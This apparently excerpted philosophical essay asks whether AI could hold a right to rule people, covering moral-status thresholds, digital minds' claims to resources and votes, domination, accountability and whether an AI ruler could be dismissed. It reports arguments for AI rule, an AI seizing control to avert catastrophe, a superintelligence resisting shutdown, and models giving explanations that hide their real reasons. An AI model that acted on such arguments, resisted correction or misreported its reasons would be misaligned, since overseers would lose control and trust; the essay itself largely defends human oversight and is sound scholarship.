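People sometimes control animals for the animals' own good. An owner may drag her dog to the vet because the dog can't understand vaccination and somebody has to decide for it. This is guardianship, which has to serve the dog's interests, so it doesn't support a being that claims the right to rule because it counts for more. It also doesn't extend to beings that can govern themselves. An adult can listen to a warning about a coming war and change her vote, which weakens the reply a supporter of AI rule might make, that people govern themselves so badly that they need a guardian too. If no human could understand some of an AI's reasons, the comparison with the dog would be closer, but only for decisions that depended on those reasons.

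Even if AI stood to people exactly as people stand to animals, that would not give it a right to rule. Suppose everything that farmers do to sheep is justified. A sheep that jumps the fence still does nothing wrong, because sheep have no duty to obey farmers. A right to rule would include such a duty. So AI might be allowed to fence people in, but people would have no duty to stay inside.

### Points inside a circle

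If moral agency protects people, it matters that some have more of it than others. Some people reason carefully and keep every promise, while others barely manage to. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls explained how people with such unequal abilities could still be moral equals. In a circle with a radius of 1, a point 0.1 from the centre and a point 0.9 from the centre are equally inside. Rawls called being inside the circle a range property, because every point within the range has it equally, whatever its distance from the centre.

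For Rawls, the range property that makes people equals is the capacity for moral personality, which is the ability to form a view of one's own good and to have a sense of justice. Anyone who has this capacity to a minimum degree is entitled to the same basic liberties as everyone else. Rawls accepted that an unusually impartial person might deserve a post as a judge, but he didn't think she deserved more liberty. An AI with the same capacity would have the same moral status as people, however much its abilities improved.

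Peter Singer objected in *Practical Ethics* (1979) that if moral personality matters so much, it isn't obvious why people with a more refined sense of justice shouldn't have a higher moral status. An employer might set a pass mark of 50 in a test and still prefer a candidate who scored 99 to one who scored 51. The choice of minimum can also look arbitrary.

Some thresholds are less arbitrary than pass marks. A person who understands a contract well enough to agree to it is bound once they sign, and the best lawyer in the country would be no more bound. Understanding matters because it makes an agreement possible, and additional understanding doesn't make the agreement count for more. Moral status might work similarly if it depends on the ability to give reasons and respond to them. But somebody who thinks status is more like a test score will want to know why this analogy fits.

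Carter (2011), in *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, offers a reason to ignore the differences above the minimum. He argues that respecting people requires treating them as "opaque", paying attention only to their outward features as agents. Suppose a tax office graded citizens' intelligence and listened to the cleverest complainants first. Many people would find this insulting even if every grade were accurate. On Carter's view, the office would be wrong to grade citizens' intelligence at all.

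Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, adds that we can focus on the range property without denying that people's abilities differ. He thinks societies construct a person's moral or political status and ought to base it on the range property rather than directly on the underlying abilities. He also argues that only an empirical property can ground equal status, so people must actually have the range property.

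This makes the threshold much less arbitrary, but it may not satisfy someone who doubts that respect requires opacity. A doctor has to examine a patient's mental capacities to assess whether the patient can consent to surgery, and anyone checking whether a being meets the threshold has to examine that being's capacities too. Carter's defence works best for the relationship between a government and its adult citizens, which is the relationship at issue here. His objection applies both to an AI government that weighs citizens' interests by their intelligence and to citizens who give an AI's interests extra weight because of its intelligence.

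### A second threshold

Even if everyone who has so far met Rawls's minimum is equal, there might be a higher threshold that no human has reached. Philosophers have mostly discussed this possibility for enhanced humans, but it applies equally to machines. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, defends it against Allen Buchanan's doubts. Buchanan thinks a being's status depends on whether it can reason about what to do and take part in holding others accountable, and that doing these things better doesn't raise its status. On his view, giving a sheep a human mind would raise its status to that of a person, but then making it a genius would not raise its status further.

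Thomas Douglas distinguishes strong thresholds from weak ones. Above a strong threshold, no improvement in ability changes a being's moral status, while above a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. Agar compares weak thresholds to the placement test at a language school. Students who score 35 and 65 might both join the intermediate Spanish class, while one who scores 90 joins the advanced class. If all human persons are in the intermediate class, a weak threshold would explain their equality as well as a strong one would, and it would leave room for a higher status.

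Jeff McMahan argues that inviolability, or protection from being sacrificed for the general good, comes in degrees. This is his reply to the objection that no being could have a higher status than persons, because persons are already inviolable. Most people accept that it could be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to save a whole town. Even if it would be right to kill one innocent person to save a million others, it might be wrong to kill one "supra-person", McMahan's term for a being of higher status, to save the same million.

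Buchanan's hardest question is what the second threshold would be. It is hard to see why being able to read a 20-volume dictionary in minutes would make a being count for more. Agar answers that we should expect to be unable to say what the threshold is, because if it is a mental capacity, anyone who fully understood it would already have it. He suggests deferring to sincere beings with much better minds, as mathematics students defer to experts who tell them that 0.999... equals 1. He thinks there probably is a status above ours.

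This is a reasonable explanation of why we can't describe a higher status, but it is poor evidence that one exists. A student can learn enough to check an expert's proof, but on Agar's account no human could ever check the claim that a higher status exists. A machine that claimed higher status for machines would also benefit from being believed. People have often claimed, sometimes sincerely, that their own group ranked above others.

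Defenders of a second threshold have a better argument against Buchanan's view that accountability is what counts for moral status. Accountability comes in degrees below the human level too, since a trained dog can learn not to bite guests and a small child can learn not to hit. If a large enough difference in degree can separate adults from dogs, perhaps another can separate machines from adults. Buchanan's side can reply that a dog can't discuss the rule or object to it, while people could do both with a machine, no matter how much better the machine was at it. I think the dispute is open, but defenders of a higher status have so far argued only that it is possible.

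Agar thinks it would be wrong to risk creating beings of higher moral status, because their needs would take precedence over ours and we have no obligation to create those needs. A machine could not use this conclusion to justify ruling us.

### Minds with more to gain

Some philosophers avoid the dispute by rejecting levels of moral status. They hold that the interests of all sentient beings matter equally, but that some beings have more at stake. On this view, a firefighter who can save either a woman or her dog, but not both, should save the woman because she would lose more by dying. No being has a higher status, but a machine with more to lose than the woman could still have a stronger claim to be rescued.

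Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use "super-patient" for a being with superhuman moral status and "super-beneficiary" for one that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They concentrate on super-beneficiaries because a being can be one without having higher moral status than ours. They assume that suitably designed AI could be conscious, and describe nine ways in which it might get more well-being from resources than people do.

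Some of these depend on how many digital minds could exist and how few resources each would need. Software is easy to copy, and a digital mind might need far less energy than a human body. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life. A faster mind might also fit many years of experience into one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than ours, partly because of chip speeds, though chip speeds have so far been a poor guide to how fast models think.

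Designers could also make digital minds better off in ways that depend on what makes a life go well. If pleasure matters, they could remove the boredom that makes a tenth slice of cake worse than the first. They might also create pleasures as intense as the worst pains. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution may have made pain stronger than pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. If satisfying preferences matters, designers could build a mind whose main wish was that at least fourteen stars exist. Many philosophers would consider such a wish too odd to count, but a digital mind could also want friendship or knowledge and get it with few resources in a virtual world.

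A simple utilitarian, who cares only about total well-being, would have to give everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out if people were no longer useful. Most moral theories don't go that far, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that many would still give such minds a strong claim to public money. If every digital mind received the same basic income as a person, a fast-growing digital population could soon reduce everyone's share below what a human needs to live.

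Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which humans keep 0.01% of resources and digital minds get the rest. A utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. They think ordinary people might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because advanced AI would make even a tiny share enormous. This estimate depends on a very optimistic forecast of future wealth.

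None of these claims gives its holder a right to rule. A patient with a burst appendix has a stronger claim on the surgeon's time than a patient with a sprained ankle, but he can't give orders to the ward. Shulman and Bostrom mention white rhinos as a minority that people protect at great expense, but nobody thinks this entitles the rhinos to govern. Stronger protection against harm doesn't bring authority either. A foreign ambassador is immune from arrest in the host country but has no power to make its laws.

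If digital minds had a large enough claim to resources, people could still be left with very little power. Digital minds that owned 99.99% of everything would probably control most of what happened, whatever the constitution said. But someone would first have to decide how strong their claim was, and they would be badly placed to judge it themselves because they stand to gain from the answer. Similarly, a doctor, rather than the patient, decides that a burst appendix gets priority.

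### Votes for digital minds

Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that AI could gain political power without any claim to superior status. If digital minds matter morally, he says, a liberal society should give them political rights, and they could be so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions. He compares this to each new generation taking over from the last without anybody deciding to hand over power. He adds that in a world full of digital minds, the only way to prevent a handover would be to disenfranchise them.

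For example, if 8 billion people shared the world with 80 billion digital minds and everyone had one vote, the digital minds would have about 91% of the votes. But this argument depends on equality and numbers, so speed, stamina and intelligence don't strengthen it. Even an AI more intelligent than everyone else combined would have only one vote in 88 billion. The digital minds might also disagree with each other, and some could vote with humans against giving the most intelligent AI power.

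The argument also depends on digital minds being able to have rights, which nobody has established. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) says it is not obvious whether present or near-term AI is conscious to any degree. The emotion-like patterns that Anthropic found in Claude don't settle the question.

Adelstein replies to such doubts that even a small chance of sentience matters because there could be so many digital minds. If there were a trillion of them and a 1% chance that they were sentient, the expected number of sentient digital minds would be 10 billion, which is more than the number of people alive. This is a good reason to avoid treating them cruelly, since caution might require little sacrifice, but a much weaker reason to let them vote. If they turned out to have no feelings or desires, people would have given control of their governments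 to whoever designed the software. But if they were sentient and people gave them no say, the injustice could be enormous.

To qualify for a vote, digital minds would need not only sentience but also an understanding of what they were voting on and membership in the community whose laws they were helping to make. Cows are probably sentient and don't vote, and a tourist can't vote in the country she is visiting, even if she is a fully capable moral agent. Some digital minds might meet both of the further conditions. Shulman and Bostrom note that people may have closer ties to an AI that works as their assistant or administrator than to human strangers on the other side of the world.

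### Counting copies

Suppose a digital mind qualifies for a vote and then makes 1,000 copies of itself on the morning of an election. If each copy can vote, elections will go to whoever can afford the most hardware. A candidate who was losing by 520,000 votes to 480,000 could win with 40,001 loyal copies. At $10 each to run for the day, those copies would cost about $400,000.

Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of an AI is a new person or the same person running in another place, so it isn't clear how many individuals an AI and its 1,000 copies would be. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, which would be a reason to count every copy when preventing suffering. But the copies would not bring 1,000 separate judgements to an election. If 1,001 independent voters are each right 52% of the time,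 the majority is right about 90% of the time. If the voters are instead an original and its 1,000 copies, all reasoning identically from the same information, the majority is right only 52% of the time.

One solution is to make a mind share its vote with its copies, so that the original and its 1,000 copies would each have 1/1,001 of a vote. This removes the incentive to make copies before an election, but it becomes unfair as the copies' lives diverge. After ten years, one might be teaching in Leeds and another designing bridges in Peru, with different friends and opinions, and each would still have less than a thousandth of a vote because of a decision the original made.

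Another solution is to regulate copying. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies must either change the rule of one person, one vote or control the creation of such minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest requiring permits, or a deposit large enough to support each new mind. They test whether such rules would discriminate against machines by asking what people would accept for themselves. If humans could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, countries would probably limit that too.

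Even if the number of new minds were limited, designers could still choose how those minds vote. Shulman and Bostrom consider building digital minds that willingly protect human rights and property, and think this could be defensible, partly because a designer has to give a new mind some preferences. But a political party could use the same technique to build minds that willingly supported the party. A law on digital voters would therefore have to specify which preferences designers may build in, and existing voters would have to agree on it before the new ones arrived.

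## Objections from freedom, equality and accountability

If an AI would decide better than people and aims to do good, some familiar arguments against epistocracy, or rule by experts, lose their force. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (2025), Sean Donahue defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is likelier to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to it. His definition rules out the objection that a large and varied group decides better than a few experts, because the AI also decides better than the group.

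Donahue still rejects AI rule. His "Collective Moral Achievement Objection" is that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as a group rather than as individuals, enough opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement.

Suppose two countries ban child labour. In one, citizens campaign for twenty years and lose two votes before winning the third. In the other, a governing AI issues the ban one morning. Children are equally safe afterwards, but only the first country's people have done something together that they can be proud of. People in the second can still be brave and generous in their own lives, but they can't take credit for a good law that the AI made.

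This objection applies even if the machine makes no mistakes. It also allows AI advice, since citizens who asked an AI what a ban would cost and then voted for it would still have achieved something. But the children who worked in factories during the twenty-year campaign suffered in the meantime, and it would be hard to tell them the achievement was worth the wait. A supporter of AI rule could add that handing power to a wise machine would itself be a great moral achievement, though it might leave people no chance of another. Donahue's objection is a good reason to leave some important decisions to people even if they would decide slightly worse, but it is much weaker when many people would die as a result of a worse decision.

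An instrumentalist could accept all this and add moral achievement to the list of good results. Other objections don't depend on results. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates instrumental objections to epistocratic approaches to AI, which are about consequences, from non-instrumental ones, such as the objection that these approaches would impose values on people or dominate them. If domination is wrong whatever its consequences, making the AI wiser would not answer that objection.

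### A kind master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that once computers got control, people would survive at their sufferance. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a kind owner would not make this an acceptable future. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it has:

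- the capacity to interfere,
- on an arbitrary basis,
- in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference is arbitrary if the powerful party can choose it at will and nothing forces that party to take account of the interests and opinions of the people affected. The powerful party can dominate someone without ever interfering.

Suppose a woman lives rent-free in her uncle's flat, and he can evict her whenever he likes. He is fond of her and never would, but she still laughs at his jokes and doesn't mention the boyfriend he would dislike. If he signed a five-year lease, he would be no more or less kind, but she could stop being so careful. Pettit's "eyeball test" asks whether people can look each other in the eye without this sort of fear or deference.

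Someone who thinks freedom is just the absence of interference would say that the niece was free all along. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Seth Lazar (2022) takes a position in between, on which both wrongful interference and the risk of it reduce freedom. If the chance that the uncle will wrongly evict her is one in a million, she is almost completely free by Lazar's definition but not free by Pettit's, because the uncle could still evict her. Developers could therefore make people freer in Lazar's sense by making an AI ruler more reliable, but no amount of reliability would make them free in Pettit's.

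Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only when this served people's interests would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. A government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can challenge its decisions and stop it if it fails to convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing it. But writers on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every field, generally assume that it could defeat human attempts to limit its power. Only its goodwill would then protect people. Sparrow thinks this would be true even if the AI asked people what they wanted and did it.

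Designers might try to make the machine incapable of wanting to harm anyone. Sparrow agrees that freedom would require something like this, but he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He also warns that a machine with fixed motives might keep a mistaken idea of people's interests forever. Adelstein, by contrast, wants AI rulers that keep revising their values, but those rulers might also lose their goodwill.

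Sparrow's argument is a stronger objection to building a superintelligence than to letting one govern. If a machine could overpower everyone, people would be at its mercy even if it held no office and was used only to forecast the weather. Sparrow accepts this and concludes that people should reconsider whether to research AI at all. His argument does not cover a weaker machine that courts and voters could stop.

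Pettit's standard may also be too strict. The philosopher Thomas Simpson (2017) objected that enough of a person's neighbours, acting together, could always overpower him, so by that standard nobody would ever be free. Pettit's supporters can reply that organising such a group is difficult and that laws make it harder. But that reply relies on how likely interference is, which moves them towards Lazar's definition.

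### Whether a machine can dominate anyone

For Pettit, only an agent can dominate, because only an agent can choose to interfere. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, use this to defend replacing officials' discretion in applying the law with automatic decisions. A police officer who needs "reasonable suspicion" to search someone has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as suspicious, so people have a reason to be polite to him. A traffic camera has no will and can't respond to politeness. Sparks and Jayaram conclude that Pettit's followers should welcome the change, partly because people can predict automatic decisions better.

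This is a good argument for traffic cameras, but Sparks and Jayaram limit it to administering the law. They also acknowledge in a footnote that part of their case would change if a highly advanced AI had something equivalent to a will. An AI that governed would have to choose between goals, interpret vague standards and respond to events that no rule covers. It would therefore have at least as much discretion as the police officer, whether or not it felt anything. A machine capable of governing people would probably not be simple enough to avoid dominating them.

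One practical test is whether people have a reason to curry favour with the machine. They have no reason to flatter a traffic camera. But if an AI judge read defendants' letters, remembered who had criticised it and could shorten a sentence, defendants would write very carefully, even if philosophers still disagreed about whether it had a will.

Some of Pettit's successors think domination doesn't need an agent. Dorothea Gädeke, whom Sparks and Jayaram discuss, imagines an armed mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower men as well as women, but in her view he does not dominate the men, because society gives them no lower standing than his. If domination depends on standing, a machine without a will could contribute to it, for example by marking everyone from one district as unreliable in every government database. Sparks and Jayaram accept that on this view Pettit's followers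 have no special reason to favour automation.

### The people behind the machine

Even if a machine has no will, the people who control it do. Lazar (2024) says in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that a person's relations with a bot have so far been reducible to relations with the people who design or deploy it, though he thinks generative AI may change this. His earlier paper gives the example of COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Before such software, nobody could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions without going through legislatures and courts. The chief executive of the company that makes COMPAS could influence them by telling the engineers to use a different definition of fairness.

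Sparks and Jayaram reply that laws can also serve whoever writes them. But a legislator who has to write a general rule in advance has less power over any one person than an official who decides case by case, and people can plan around a rule they know. A bank's automatic loan system might still only carry out the bankers' wishes. Sparks and Jayaram think a public system would avoid this if the people's representatives introduced it, citizens could contest its decisions, and it gave weight only to factors that everyone could accept.

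A tax program could meet those conditions. It would be harder for a general-purpose model to meet them, because its maker can replace it overnight, which might change the rules people had planned around without any legislator voting on the change. Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, also worries that companies or governments might use AI to seize power. He suggests an international project to build the most influential AIs, or strict regulation of who may create them. This would restrain private owners, but there would also need to be limits on the people who ran the project.

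If a system met Sparks and Jayaram's conditions, citizens would control it through their representatives. It would administer their laws, so it would have much less power than AI's supporters claim for it in step 6.

### Equal treatment that people can see

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano bases democracy on equality. He argues that because people disagree about justice, misjudge each other's interests and tend to favour their own, institutions must treat people as equals in a way that people can see. Voting does this because everyone knows that each person has one vote.

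Suppose an AI gives one village a bridge and another a school, after calculating that both villages gain equally. It may be right, but the people without a bridge can't tell its decision from favouritism. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Tony Rost, 2026) applies Christiano's idea to rulers far more capable than the people they govern. Rost notes that people might be unable to tell whether such a ruler was treating them as equals, even if it was.

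A defender could suggest rerunning the decision with the two villages' names swapped, to see whether the AI would still put the bridge in the same place. This would expose simple favouritism, but the villagers may disagree about whether a shorter journey to work matters as much as a better school, and the test would not settle that. Elections have a similar weakness, because everyone can see that a donor has only one vote, but not how much influence he gained over dinner with the minister.

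### Whether a machine can make people inferior

The philosopher Niko Kolodny also defends democracy by appeal to equality. He starts from people's complaint against being someone else's inferior. If one man on a street could decide alone how late everyone may play music, he would rank above his neighbours, even if he chose a sensible hour. Nobody would rank above anyone else if they all had the same opportunity to influence the rule.

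Influence would also be equal if nobody had any. Sparks and Jayaram point out that Kolodny allows for this. A lottery for military service, for example, gives nobody a say over who has to serve, and nobody is inferior to a lottery. Kolodny also writes favourably about inherited laws, because the people who made them are dead and can't be anyone's social superiors. Sparks and Jayaram think automated systems have the same advantage.

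On this view, a governing machine might even make people more equal, since there would be no president and a billionaire would have no more say than his gardener. That is a serious point in the machine's favour, provided that its makers can't adjust it to suit themselves. But a permanent AI ruler would differ from inherited laws. James Madison is no longer alive to oppose amendments to what he wrote, while a governing machine would still be issuing new orders and could respond to attempts to change the old ones.

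Whether the machine itself would be anyone's superior depends on what it is. Kolodny's complaint is about being inferior to other people, so it doesn't apply to a traffic camera. But if an AI were a moral agent, as people are, it would be strange if those who took orders from it were not its inferiors just because it ran on chips. Supporters who praise the AI as a wise moral agent therefore make it harder for themselves to answer the complaint by saying that it is only a machine.

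*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimacy depends on conditional authorisation among relative equals. If people thought an AI adviser was superintelligent, nobody would feel qualified to reject its judgement, and they would defer to it blindly. That would damage the kind of self-respect that depends on seeing oneself as someone who can make valid claims on others. The paper recommends using AI to help a community discover what it wants, without making the results binding.

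People trust surgeons without losing their self-respect, so deference alone can't be the problem. The worry that deference undermines self-respect is more convincing when the question is what people owe each other. A citizen who thinks pensioners deserve more money, but drops the idea whenever a machine's answer contradicts it, has stopped taking her own claims seriously.

### Reasons people can follow

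John Rawls argued that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. He thought governments should justify fundamental decisions with public reasons, which people can accept whatever their religion or philosophy. For example, a government could justify a constitutional rule by saying that it protects everyone's freedom of speech, but not by saying that it is God's will.

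AI could fail to give such reasons in two ways, which Rost calls opacity and incomprehensibility. Its reasoning is opaque if a company keeps it secret or if researchers lack the tools to examine it, and better laws and science could fix both. It is incomprehensible if people could examine all of it and still not follow it. A diligent reader can follow even a judge's 200-page opinion, because judge and reader have similar minds. Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible, since it would lose its advantage if it used only reasoning that people could follow.

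A defender can reply that the machine could find a policy by a process people can't understand and then give a simpler argument for it. A chess program searches millions of positions, but a good player can often see from a few moves why its sacrifice works. Rawls asks for a justification that citizens can accept, which needn't describe how the ruler arrived at the policy. However, the machine could offer an acceptable justification for a policy it chose for other reasons. Models in the hiring experiment did something similar when their written explanations left out race and sex.

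Public reason also leaves many decisions about automated systems unsettled. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, point out that Rawls meant it for constitutional essentials, and that most of these decisions are much more detailed. Suppose a program predicts which of 1,000 defendants will reoffend. One setting wrongly flags 100 harmless people and misses 50 dangerous ones, while a stricter setting wrongly flags 200 and misses 20. Reasonable people can prefer either setting, and no reason they all accept settles the choice. Stone and Mittelstadt therefore look to democratic authorisation, which gives each citizen equal influence over such choices.

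Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's options without their being able to shape yours. When power is used to govern, he requires that reasonably competent members of the community be able to determine that it is legitimate and has proper authority. A ruler therefore owes some explanations to the whole community as well as to the person affected. A woman with a false welfare debt wants to know which payslip will disprove it, but the public also needs to know whether the scheme is lawful, which Robodebt's letters to individuals did not reveal.

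According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar holds that a governing system must reveal its decision rules and show that its training data are appropriate evidence, that its procedure is robust, and that it can make the right decisions for the right reasons. Not everyone would have to understand the system, so auditors, journalists and rival experts could probably do much of the checking. A tax AI might meet these requirements, but an AI that took a country to war for reasons no auditor could follow would not, even if those reasons were excellent.

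### Questions, penalties and blame

An explanation is of little use if nobody can act on it. Rost follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in dividing accountability into transparency, answerability and the possibility of sanctions. A central bank, for example, publishes its minutes, its head answers legislators' questions, and politicians can replace her. Any one of these checks can be weak while the others remain strong.

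Rost argues that all three checks would weaken together under a far more capable AI, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the AI's work. If each check catches 70% of serious abuses and the checks fail independently, 2.7% (0.3³) of those abuses escape all three. If the checks all miss the same abuses, 30% escape.

Sanctions are a particular problem because software has no salary to lose or reputation to worry about. A defender of AI rule could reply that engineers repair a faulty lift rather than punish it, and that repair prevents the next accident better than punishment would. This reply is good as long as somebody is able and allowed to repair the AI ruler.

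Sparks and Jayaram defend automation, but they note that it might take away citizens' ability to judge the officials who judge them. If a magistrate treats a man with contempt, he can resent her and tell her so, and she may feel it. He can criticise a program, but resenting it makes little sense. He could blame its designers, but they may honestly say that they never foresaw his case. Sparks and Jayaram are unsure how much this matters, and remark that society isn't like a marriage. Many defendants would probably prefer a fair sentence from a machine to an unfair one from a judge they could resent.

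### Rost's six tests

Rost combines many of these concerns into six tests. He applies them to a fairly modest proposal, in which a superintelligent AI has authority over one specified area, such as checking that countries comply with treaties. Under the constitution, people can override or dissolve it, and they must reauthorise it periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job.

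| Test | Question | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the justification for its power? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
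| Resilience | Can government carry on if it fails? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Accountability | Can people demand answers and impose penalties? | Depends mainly on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would persist however people built the system he describes. Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level that can make them effectively. An AI could outgrow its mandate because legislatures, impressed by its work, kept giving it more to do. It might exceed its powers in a crisis and perform so well that people forgave it. Or the boundaries of its mandate might be unclear, since a fishing treaty, for example, also affects ports and jobs. Rost thinks independent reviewers who could enforce its limits might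 help. He also suggests using several AIs that check each other to make the system more resilient. They would presumably need different designs, or they might share the same fault.

Legitimacy and non-domination are harder because, according to Rost, political theorists have always taken for granted "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled. They didn't need to state this assumption while every ruler was human. Rawls's citizens must be able to follow a justification, Pettit's to recognise arbitrary interference, and Raz's to assess an authority's record.

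Rost considers the objection that his result is circular. He takes his tests largely from democratic and republican theory and applies them to a being that he defines as far beyond human abilities, so it is bound to fail. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, and that a failure may expose a limit of the theory rather than a fault in the AI. Defenders of AI rule could use the second reply to argue that citizens have needed rulers they could understand only because human rulers so often abuse their power. Rost says that a more permissive theory would need another basis for legitimacy, perhaps outcomes, and some protection against arbitrary interference that didn't depend on people contesting decisions. He leaves open whether anyone could build such a theory without giving up commitments central to democracy.

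The legitimacy problem also depends largely on whether the machine's reasoning would be incomprehensible. Rost concedes that if it were only opaque, the problem would become a technical one. Even now, few citizens can follow a central bank's economic models, so most rely on rival economists who can. Rival AIs might check an AI ruler's reasoning in the same way, but citizens would then need some way to decide which AI to believe.

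### Representatives, children and the stakes

Adelstein's replies would apply to most of these objections. He says that voters already leave most decisions to representatives, that few people mind that children can't vote, and that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments researchers develop. He also finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for its results.

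He is right that people can be free and equal without making every decision themselves. But representatives have power because voters gave it to them and can take it back. Children get the vote when they grow up, and cancer researchers don't make laws. Stone and Mittelstadt use a case much like that of Maria and her shrewd neighbour to argue that good results and fair methods don't settle who should be in charge.

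Adelstein also argues that if disenfranchising people is wrong, AIs with better moral judgement would realise this and leave more decisions to people. They might, but people would then have a say only because the AIs thought they should. Similarly, the uncle might offer his niece a lease if he came to believe she deserved one, but until then she would still have to please him.

His argument about the stakes is harder to dismiss. He expects nearly all future minds to be digital and thinks people are more likely than AIs to neglect them. He estimates that a handover to AIs would benefit at least billions of beings for every human who lost a say. He would take away one person's vote to prevent a war that wiped out a continent, and most people would probably agree. If his numbers are even roughly right, it would be unreasonable to insist on human participation regardless of the consequences.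 But they depend on digital minds being sentient and very numerous, on AIs treating them better than people would, and on human legislators being unable to protect them by law.

High stakes can also justify a use of power without making the ruler legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, whose government was illegitimate but still had an overriding reason to enforce the law against murder. Similarly, an AI might be right to take control to prevent a catastrophe, but people could still justifiably object to who was ruling them.

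Adelstein suggests a compromise in which people control the solar system and AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. This would answer much of Donahue's objection, because people would still govern themselves and could achieve things together. It would not satisfy Pettit, because AIs with nearly all the universe's resources could take the solar system too if they changed their minds.

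### A ruler people can dismiss

The comparison with representatives works only if people can also remove the AI government. Suppose it has a 1% chance each year of going permanently wrong, perhaps because its values drift. It then has about a 61% chance of staying good for 50 years. If nobody can remove it, people should expect about 11 bad years out of the 50. If they always notice the failure and replace the AI within four years, they should expect at most about two.

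A defender could answer that human governments go wrong more often. If voters choose a bad one 30% of the time, they will have 15 bad years out of 50, which is more than under the permanent AI. These percentages are invented, so they can't show whether people or machines would govern better, but they do show that being able to remove a given machine can matter a great deal.

Voters might dismiss a good AI by mistake, but a vote every few years on whether to keep it interferes much less than the veto over each decision that Adelstein criticises. In Adelstein's chess example, Carlsen's sponsors could decline to renew his contract at the end of the season without interfering with any of his moves.

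Adelstein's comparison with one generation taking over from the last is limited, because each generation grows old and has to make way for the next. An AI doesn't age, so its rule would need another way to end, such as a fixed term. Otherwise a handover would permanently settle who decides, even if the AI's values kept changing.

People might also come to depend on the AI too much to dismiss it. Stone and Mittelstadt note that people become reluctant to question an institution's legitimacy as it becomes part of their daily lives. If, after thirty years of AI government, nobody at the tax office could assess a tax return, voters might keep an AI they distrusted because they couldn't manage without it. A country could reduce this risk by making officials work without the AI for a week each year.

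The AI would also have to accept its dismissal. Rost writes that it might do so because it values being open to correction, is designed so that it can't resist, is too weak to resist, or concludes that keeping people's trust helps it govern. Nobody has yet demonstrated a design that would restrain a superintelligence against its will. In Alexander's argument, soldiers can refuse to help a tyrant. If AI had replaced them too, dismissal might work only if the AI ruler agreed to go.
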